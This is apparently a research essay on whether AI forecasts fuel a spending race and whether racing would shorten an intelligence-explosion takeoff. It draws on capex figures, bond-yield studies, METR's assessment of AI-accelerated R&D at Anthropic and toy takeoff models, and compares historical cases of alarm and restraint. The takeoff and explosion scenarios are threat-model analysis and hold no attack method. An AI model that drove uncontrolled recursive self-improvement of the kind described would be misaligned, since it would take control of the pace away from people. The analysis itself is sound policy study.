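| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 785–805 |

Microsoft's figures for 2024 and 2025 cover financial years ending in June, so the years don't match exactly and its jump in 2026 looks larger than it is. Some of the money also goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Still, Wachter and Wachter's slightly lower forecast of $755 billion for 2026 is about 2.4% of American GDP, while investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s.

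Microsoft's spending rose from $28 billion to $44 billion in the financial year that ended in June 2024, the month *Situational Awareness* came out. Neither that essay nor the later *AI 2027* can have caused that increase. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and Microsoft was both OpenAI's main investor and its cloud supplier. The forecasts could have contributed to the much larger increases that followed, but those increases continued a boom that began before either forecast was published.

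Executives mostly explain the spending by citing customer demand. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had grown by 48% in a year, and Google Cloud's had more than doubled. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that the company's cloud business would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He admitted that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence in the companies' results and found none for Amazon or Google.

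Meta is a partial exception. Mark Zuckerberg has named its main AI group Superintelligence Labs, and Meta has no large cloud business to earn back its AI spending. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. He said that if superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, it would be badly placed for the most important technology in history. He came close to saying that a shorter timeline justifies faster spending, though he didn't say whose timeline he had in mind or mention China.

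Earnings calls are also poor evidence of whether executives fear their rivals, because executives use them to address shareholders, who want to hear about paying customers. A chief executive who privately expected a rival to dominate the world would have little reason to mention it. Internal budget papers would be better evidence, particularly if they showed that a company had approved a data centre its own staff expected to lose money.

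Customer demand can also come from fear of competitors. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on its agreements to supply OpenAI and Anthropic with several gigawatts of computing capacity. If Anthropic orders chips because it is afraid that OpenAI will automate research first, Amazon can truthfully say that it is meeting customer demand, even though the demand comes from a race. To separate race-driven demand from other demand, a researcher would need to know how much of each cloud company's AI revenue comes from laboratories training new models and how much from businesses that use AI for ordinary work.

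Another approach is to work out what companies must believe to justify their spending. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest only if they expect at least to break even, and calculate that the spending projected for 2027 would break even only if AI made its own sector about 2.7 times as productive. That would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. A company could expect a boom that big without believing in an intelligence explosion. GDP gains about 40 points in their "singularity" scenario, but companies don't need to expect that to justify their present spending.

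The assumption that companies expect to break even is a problem if they are racing. A company that fears a rival's superintelligence might build data centres that it expects to lose money on. Its spending would then reflect fear, but Wachter and Wachter's method would count it as optimism about productivity. Their calculation therefore shows that a race isn't needed to explain the boom, but it can't rule one out.

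### What bond yields suggest

Share prices of AI companies can rise because investors expect profits, whether or not they think AI will transform the world. US government bonds are a cleaner test of that belief, because the Treasury pays the same amount whoever wins the AI market. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined how these bonds' yields changed around major model releases. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid, and it falls when the bond's price rises.

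Standard theory links yields to what people expect of the future. If we ignore uncertainty, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *q* + *γg*

where *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is how fast they expect their consumption to grow, and *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. The remaining term, *q*, is the yearly chance of an outcome that makes savings worthless, such as human extinction or such abundance that nobody needs money. People who expect to be rich or dead in ten years have less reason to save, so a borrower has to offer them more. Belief in a fast takeoff should therefore push yields up, whether people expect it to go well or badly. Greater uncertainty pulls the other way, because nervous people save more.

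Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell on average, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some long-term bonds. The decline began before the release and lasted about six weeks afterwards. Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by whether the forecast date for general AI moved closer afterwards on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make such forecasts. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the date moved closer, and changed much less around the other 13.

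Many other things move bond prices, so the researchers repeated the analysis with thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. After they corrected for testing many bonds, a result as strong as theirs would occur by chance about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release. With 30 days on either side, it would occur about 13% of the time, which is too often to be convincing. The windows for the later releases also overlap a good deal because those releases are close together.

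Taken at face value, the results suggest that a typical release made investors less hopeful or less afraid. With *γ* set at 2, the fall in yields matches a drop of about 0.05 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. It seems odd that good news about AI would make people expect slower growth, so economists have looked for other explanations. Kung and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would raise tax revenue much more than government spending. American debt would then be safer, and investors would accept a lower yield even though they were more optimistic.

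*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that long-term yields moved one way after companies released open models, which anyone can download and modify, and the other way after they released closed ones. Andrews and Farboodi's sample consists mostly of closed models, so the overall effect of AI progress on yields may be smaller than they found.

Bond investors seem to pay attention to AI, but these studies measure their reaction to product releases. Nobody has shown that yields moved when Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo published their forecasts, and it would be hard to show, because two or three dates are far too few to separate the effect of the forecasts from that of other news. A forecast might still affect how investors interpret a release. For example, an investor who has read about the intelligence explosion may see a better coding model as a step towards it.

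### A scenario that moved share prices

Published scenarios can move share prices quickly. In February 2026 Citrini Research, which writes an investment newsletter, published a fictional memo from 2028 in which AI had put many office workers out of work and caused a financial crisis. On the next trading day, shares fell in several of the companies and industries the memo described as vulnerable. New American tariffs were also worrying investors at the time, so the memo was not the only cause.

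A fall like this shows that some investors changed their minds or expected others to. As with the queue outside Merton's bank, a trader who thinks a scenario is nonsense may still sell if he expects everyone else to believe it. The fall shows much less about investment in AI, which depends on plans that companies make years ahead. In January the four largest spenders expected to invest about $640 billion in 2026, and by July they expected to invest at least $720 billion. The memo evidently didn't lead them to cut back, and it may even have encouraged them, since AI that can replace office workers would be extremely valuable to whoever sells it.

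Ordinary earnings reports have had larger effects. Alphabet lost almost 13% of its value, about $500 billion, on one day in October 2026 after its revenue and earnings fell short of expectations. It was the company's worst trading day ever. Google Cloud was growing quickly, but investors worried about the search business, and Alphabet was spending more cash than it brought in.

Investors' beliefs about AI may matter more from now on. For most of the boom, the biggest companies could pay for data centres out of their own profits, so they didn't need to convince anyone else to fund them. But over the year to September 2026, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70% to about $62 billion. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. If they have to borrow much of it, they will need to persuade lenders that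 the data centres will pay for themselves, and they could use a forecast of superintelligence by 2028 to do so.

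## Whether more racing would make the takeoff faster

If forecasts do help AI companies raise money, that money could make a takeoff start sooner and could also change how long it lasts. The effect on the start date is fairly easy to estimate. The effect on the takeoff's length is harder to estimate, because a race would speed up a takeoff in some ways and slow it down in others.

### What a doubling of spending buys

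The compute that companies use to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates from a research organisation that tracks the industry. Suppose that a takeoff starts once somebody can train a model with a certain amount of compute. Suppose also that a race makes companies spend twice as much as they otherwise would have, from now on. If compute grows by a factor of *g* a year and the race multiplies it by *m*, the threshold arrives earlier by

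ln *m* / ln *g* years.

With *m* = 2 and *g* = 5, this is 0.69/1.61, or 0.43 years. Doubling spending therefore brings the takeoff forward by about five months, however far away the threshold is.

That is close to an upper limit, because twice the money rarely buys twice the compute. The table shows how the saving shrinks, and what happens if compute grows more slowly than it does now.

| Extra compute from the race | Months saved at fivefold yearly growth | Months saved at 2.5-fold yearly growth |
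|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Chips are the first limit. Demand still exceeds supply, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes, so if every company doubled its budget at once, much of the extra money would go on higher prices. But one company could still outbid the others, and since a takeoff can start at a single company, that could bring it forward even if the world's supply of chips didn't grow.

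Construction and power are slower to respond. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, takes around two years to build. A new site funded in December 2026 would start running at about the start of 2029, too late to affect a takeoff that begins in 2027 or 2028. On the same timeline, a gigawatt site built in response to *Situational Awareness* could have opened no earlier than mid-2026, and one built in response to *AI 2027* could open no earlier than about May 2027.

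Companies have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that training runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027. Companies could make up for the lost growth by using more chips, but chips are already scarce.

The right-hand column of the table matters because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than that by taking a larger share of the total. Others probably still own most of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI expects the top laboratories' growth to depend more on total chip production once they hold more of it. Extra compute then becomes harder to get, but each extra chip saves more time.

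A race could have a much larger effect if it were the reason spending kept growing. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Together these roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in compute. If spending stayed flat, a 25-fold increase in compute would take about eight years instead of two. That six-year difference is as large as the effect of the crash programme in the toy forecast model.

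A race would matter that much only if fear of rivals explained nearly all of the growth, and customers seem to explain a good deal of it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, so its customers could plausibly pay for much of the increase. Racing therefore probably shifts the date by between a few weeks and a year or so, though nobody has measured the effect.

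### Spare chips

Racing early could make the takeoff slower. Altman argued in a February 2023 OpenAI blog post that reaching AGI sooner would probably mean a gentler takeoff, because the world would have built up less unused computing power by then. AI researchers call this reserve a compute overhang.

The idea is that once AI can do research, a company can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow. If others own most of the world's chips, the company can expand this workforce very quickly by buying or renting them. A company that already has most of the chips must wait for factories to make more.

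For example, suppose the world has 20 million advanced chips and the leading company has 2 million. When the takeoff starts, the company could in principle expand its supply tenfold. If a race has already led it to buy 8 million of the 20 million, it can expand only 2.5-fold. But if the race has also led manufacturers to make more chips, so that the world has 60 million, the company can expand 7.5-fold, which restores most of the reserve.

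Altman's argument therefore works better for buying existing chips than for building more. OpenAI has since done both. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. Nothing on that scale followed, but in January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced plans to invest $500 billion in Stargate, starting with $100 billion. OpenAI's spending on compute has been roughly tripling each year.

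New chips can add to the reserve even if companies put them to work immediately, because most of that work is not AI research. A company can stop using a chip to answer customers' questions and give it to an automated researcher instead, probably within days. So the reserve includes idle chips and every chip that a company would be willing to take away from its customers, and it is growing quickly.

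Even if Altman was right about speed, a company that uses up spare chips gets a slower takeoff by starting it earlier, which leaves less time to prepare. The company also can't easily check how much slower the takeoff was, since it never sees the one that would have happened later.

### Testing, research and stopping midway

Other effects of a race would make the takeoff faster. Companies that fear their rivals may spend less time testing each model before they use it to build the next one. Shorter testing could matter more during a takeoff than it does now, as a simple calculation shows.

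Suppose that each generation of AI takes four months to build and two to test. If a company cuts testing to two weeks, it produces a generation every four and a half months instead of every six, which is a third more per year. Now suppose that automated research has reduced the building time to one month. Cutting testing from two months to two weeks then doubles the pace. As research gets faster, testing takes up a larger share of the time each generation needs, so a company gains more speed by cutting it.

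Shorter tests would speed up the takeoff only if companies finish testing a model before they use it in their own research. If they already use new models internally while testing them for release, shorter tests would change the release date but not the speed of the takeoff. There is also little public evidence that fear of rivals has shortened testing so far.

A race could also lead companies to move chips from serving customers to research. A company that only wanted profit would weigh the lost revenue against better products later, but one that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might give up the revenue, since money would be worth little to the loser.

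Third, racing makes a company less likely to pause partway through a takeoff. A six-month pause would make a one-year takeoff last eighteen months, so a race that prevents the pause can matter as much as a large increase in compute. To pause, a company also has to notice in time that it should. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a company can be unsure whether it passed a threshold months ago, it could get far into a fast takeoff before deciding whether to pause.

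### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Much of a takeoff's speed would come from the technology, regardless of what companies feared. The best evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

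METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It based the public part of its case on an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have looked unusually slow in the earlier period, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

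METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause but had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about that role. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

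Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement to an uncomfortable degree. The result seems to have surprised people, which makes it easier to trust. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% this year.

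A takeoff requires the pace of progress to keep rising, so a single doubling isn't necessarily the start of one. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The new method more than doubled the pace, which then stayed steady. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a sustained rise in the pace over the next year.

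There is also a dispute about how much credit AI deserves. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and that this is separate from the compute that trains the final model. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, a sensible company will want about ten times as much compute for their experiments. Labour then accounts for 55% of the combined gain and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. But the calculation assumes that Anthropic could get the extra compute without paying much more for each chip. If it couldn't, AI's share would be larger.

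Tadepalli's distinction is useful for judging the effect of a race, because money can't directly make AI a better researcher but can buy research compute, and a government could slow progress by restricting that compute. One could still say that AI caused the whole gain, since the company bought the compute to keep up with its AI.

### How a software explosion would work

In September 2026 GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, whose many authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The analysis describes the same feedback loop as Aschenbrenner's essay and considers two of the same obstacles, that ideas get harder to find and that some tasks resist automation. According to the analysis, preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome both and compress years of progress into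 months.

Like Katzke and Futerman, they warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke a conflict. Their recommendations include a limit on how fast capabilities grow and ways to verify international agreements. Such a limit would work only if people could still control the pace, which would be harder if AI itself drove most of the progress.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, tried to calculate how much AI must be helping researchers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She treats AI capability as the product of training compute and better software. If each used to supply half of all progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times for software.

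She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate to about ten times. Some Anthropic employees put the figure as high as twelve in informal polls, though METR gave the polls little weight. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

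Her answer depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with compute. In a July note, a researcher at METR (2026) guessed that research and development would go twice as fast if researchers were only about 3.5 times as productive. Tadepalli's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, produces the same result, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. But if the exponent were 0.3, tripling the pace of software progress would take almost forty times the labour.

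The same formula can describe a full explosion. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency lets a company run twice as much AI labour on the same chips. By itself, this would make research 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. But ideas also get harder to find, so suppose each doubling also divides the speed by 2^*h*. If *h* is below 0.55, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress explodes, while above 0.55 each takes longer and progress slows.

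Suppose, for illustration, that software efficiency first doubles in six months and that a takeoff consists of ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient. A race that doubles the chips available for research doubles both the number of AIs doing research and the number of experiments they can run, so research goes twice as fast.

| How quickly ideas get harder | Takeoff with the original chips | Takeoff with twice the chips |
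|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*h* = 0.3) | 31 months | 16 months |
| Quickly (*h* = 0.7) | 100 months | 50 months |

Doubling the chips halves the takeoff time in both cases, while the difference in *h* changes it more than threefold. More importantly, extra chips can't move *h* across 0.55, so in this model a race can speed up an explosion but can't cause one where the technology doesn't allow it.

Nobody knows the true value of *h*. Epoch AI warns that changing some assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change the estimates by almost a factor of ten. Much of that progress may also come from better data, or from a few methods that help most in very large training runs. If so, software couldn't double ten times on the same chips, and the takeoff would need new ones. That would make it slower, but money, and therefore racing, would affect its speed more.

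### A race without a takeoff

The strongest link in the loop is now that better AI speeds up AI research. METR's evidence for this link is incomplete, but the link doesn't depend on anyone believing a forecast. Extra money also leads to an earlier start, though chip shortages and construction times probably limit the difference to months unless fear of rivals is driving most of the growth in spending.

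The link from more racing to a shorter takeoff is the weakest. Racing could lengthen the takeoff by using up spare chips early, or shorten it by leading companies to build more chips, cut tests and refuse to pause. Overall, it would probably shorten the takeoff, mainly because racing companies would find it so hard to stop. But this is a judgement about how people would behave in a situation that has not happened yet.

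A forecast could therefore produce a race but no takeoff. Suppose officials and investors believe a prediction of superintelligence by 2028 and pay for an enormous expansion, but *h* turns out to be 0.7, or the last tenth of a researcher's job takes a decade to automate. Companies would release better models for a while, each at greater expense, and governments would be left with rivalry, secrecy and debt.

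METR's findings make this less likely than it seemed in 2024, when Aschenbrenner had little automated research to cite, but they don't rule it out, because they cover only one company's progress on tasks with clear answers. If Anthropic's pace levels off at about twice the old rate while its research compute keeps growing, that would suggest new ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI is getting better at finding them.

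## When alarm has led to restraint

If racing would shorten a takeoff mainly by making companies unwilling to stop, it matters a lot whether alarm can make them stop. Governments have heard many warnings of worldwide catastrophe since 1945 and have sometimes acted together in response. There is also a short record of how governments and AI companies have reacted to warnings about AI.

### Ten warnings about human survival

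Critics of *Situational Awareness* drew on the work of Nathan Sears, who wrote his 2023 University of Toronto dissertation on why states fail to protect humanity as a whole. He compared ten attempts to persuade governments that something threatened human survival. He counted an attempt as a failure if people with a legitimate claim to speak on the subject proposed extraordinary measures but states still did too little to reduce or neutralise the danger.

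By that standard, four attempts succeeded at least partly: those on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole. Six failed: those on international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later climate emergency campaign, biodiversity loss and AI.

An online obituary, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reprints the dissertation's abstract. Sears thought that whether states acted together against a shared danger depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or treated each other as rivals. He studied atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI in detail, and identified three influences on how leaders saw a danger: how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had influence and what they wanted, and what the leaders themselves believed. He found that states failed to act together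 when they feared another country more than the shared danger.

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and offered to give up its own bombs once the authority was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. Neither government trusted the other enough to accept its terms, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

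Sears counts four successes in ten attempts, but people can reasonably disagree about which attempts succeeded. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which included no inspections that could have exposed it. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that no attempt to present nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to all humanity has succeeded. If they are right, two of Sears's four successes no longer count, and if the convention is also excluded, only the ozone layer remains.

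The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Leaders may start to describe a danger in national terms because cooperation already looks hopeless or would mean giving up a lot. Protecting the ozone layer was fairly cheap, since companies could replace the chemicals that damaged it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention, partly because his advisers thought the armed forces could do without them. In both cases governments gave up little, which fits the result from the two-state game that restraint is easier when winning is worth less. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, adds that nuclear powers are reluctant to disarm partly because of ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of its identity. A government that sees leadership in AI as part of its country's identity might be reluctant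 to slow down for the same reason.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. They knew little about what Soviet factories were making, so they estimated what the factories could make if Moscow gave missiles priority. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these estimates by boasting about mass production.

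President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, because American spy planes had found no large Soviet missile force. But John F. Kennedy promised during his 1960 campaign to close it. A few weeks after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the gap did not exist. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The Soviet Union probably had about four at its main missile base.

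The corrected estimate didn't end the American build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. That year McNamara admitted that this was more than the country needed. He explained that in 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles but could have built many more, so Washington had expanded its own force as insurance. Kuiken's advice to assume that China might surprise the United States in AI rests on similar reasoning.

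The Soviet Union then built the missiles that the Americans had feared. In 1972, when the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers, it had about 1,600 intercontinental missiles on land, including some under construction. The predicted Soviet lead came about a decade late. The false forecast was probably partly self-fulfilling, in that it made both arsenals larger or brought them forward, though nobody can say by how much. Moscow also had other reasons to expand, such as its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the armed forces and manufacturers supported the American programmes.

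The episode gives reason to doubt that better information would stop an AI race. Officials learned the truth fairly quickly but kept building missiles, because the ones they had already planned still seemed useful and they could not rule out a future Soviet build-up.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, Carl Sagan and four other American scientists forecast in *Science* that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block so much sunlight that temperatures far inland would fall below freezing for weeks or months, even in summer. Soviet scientists ran their own climate models and found similar effects. If the forecast was right, a country that destroyed its enemy without being hit might still starve.

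Forecasts of nuclear winter made war more frightening and made winning look less valuable. Fast-takeoff forecasts usually make winning look more valuable, so the nuclear winter forecasts should have been better at producing restraint.

Leaders on both sides of the Cold War later mentioned nuclear winter. Ronald Reagan told the New York Times in 1985 that a nuclear war might have no winner, and compared its effects with the snow that fell in summer after a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption. In a 2000 interview, Mikhail Gorbachev called the scientists' models a great stimulus to act. His statement is stronger testimony than any official has given about *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*, but he was speaking more than a decade after the events and giving a flattering explanation of his own choices.

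The dates suggest that warnings of nuclear winter were at most one cause among several. Reagan proposed removing all American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe in November 1981, two years before the *Science* paper. The two governments signed a treaty eliminating such missiles in 1987. The Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing until about 1986. Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, inherited a weak economy and wanted to spend less on weapons, and the Chernobyl accident the following year gave him a small example of nuclear disaster. Large protests in the West had also put pressure on governments before the public had heard of nuclear winter.

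Alarm also led people to different policies. In a 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon argued that nuclear winter made deterrence and Reagan's planned missile defences more important. By 1986 some climate scientists had calculated a milder cooling, which they called nuclear autumn, but negotiators still completed the 1987 treaty. The forecast probably strengthened leaders who already wanted fewer weapons, a useful effect but a much smaller one than causing arms control by itself.

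### How wording affects the public

Historical cases can't separate the wording of a warning from everything else that happened at the time, but an experiment can. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported one in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018. All of them read that the United States and China might be starting an AI arms race. One group read nothing more, while the others also read one of three messages:

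- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a national security official about a Chinese "Manhattan Project".
- A race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a warning from Elon Musk.
- A race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all humanity.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the arms race, and whether it should cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. Musk's warning reduced support for more military investment by 27%. The other messages, including the nationalist one, had little effect, and no message significantly increased support for cooperation.

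This is weak evidence that alarm leads to restraint. Three messages and two questions give six comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be about one in four. Hawking's message also gave much the same warning as Musk's but had no clear effect. The result is equally weak evidence that nationalist wording leads to racing, which is a problem for critics who expect such wording to be powerful.

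Respondents also didn't see cooperation with China and military investment as opposites. Among those who wanted cooperation, 29% also wanted more military investment. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people who warn about an arms race need to explain that one policy can interfere with the other. The US government similarly combined cooperation with competition in 2026, when it talked to China about safety and tightened chip limits in the same week.

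The experiment is now dated, since its participants had never used ChatGPT. Its messages were about weapons and war and did not mention a fast takeoff. The participants were also ordinary adults reacting to a paragraph in a survey, with nothing to decide. RAND's exercises with an imaginary president in 2025 came closer to a real decision, but their participants chose their own beliefs about AI.

### Two public calls to stop

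In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

No leading laboratory agreed to the pause. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Google released Gemini in December. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, four months after the letter. Altman did say in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't start for some time, but GPT-4 was only a month old, so this may have been the company's ordinary schedule. The compute used to train frontier language models kept growing at about the same rate.

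The letter may have had political effects. It made the risks of AI front-page news, and that July leading American companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House. In November the United States, China and other governments signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England. None of these steps limited how fast companies could make their models more capable.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he thought pausing made little sense in 2023 because a company would have had little to do with the extra time. The models couldn't yet deceive people or act on their own in ways worth studying. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing early, although companies could have used the time to improve security and governments could have written rules.

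The institute went further in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Again, no leading company stopped, and the statement had no visible effect on investment. The five largest builders of AI infrastructure roughly doubled their capital spending the following year.

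### A voluntary slowdown

In September 2026, company leaders themselves began to call for a slower pace. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government and that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Altman also scaled back OpenAI's AI development that month, writing that competition between American companies could never justify recklessness. He gave no figure that outsiders could use to calculate a delay.

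Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work on site with nearly the same access as employees. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He promised that Anthropic would take the first step on its own. The evaluators could show whether a company was keeping its promises, but letting them in doesn't slow AI development.

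Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that the evaluators had started work and announced two new measures that directly affect timing. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay.

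Few, if any, AI companies publicly held back a frontier model for safety reasons in 2024 and 2025. Still, the measures may have only a small effect on a takeoff. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each measure would delay AI that can do all of a company's AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

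| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the same model, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's researchers can keep working during the delay, so they train the AI with better methods than they would have had six weeks earlier.

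Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with a company's lead, while Lifland was considering its effect on when the technology arrives. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival gives up almost half of its lead by waiting six weeks, but if research continues everywhere, this unilateral restraint makes little difference to the date of a takeoff.

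These estimates come from a model built by *AI 2027*'s main authors, who want much more restraint, and nobody has yet measured the real delay. In Lifland's estimates, a longer waiting period delays the later milestone more than the earlier one, so it both postpones and lengthens the period between them. A pause before the takeoff would mainly change when the takeoff began.

Lifland's team would prefer to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown lasting many years. If China insisted on racing, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by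 trying to lead them. On that view, a company that slows itself by two weeks while setting the pace for everyone else may still speed up the industry overall.

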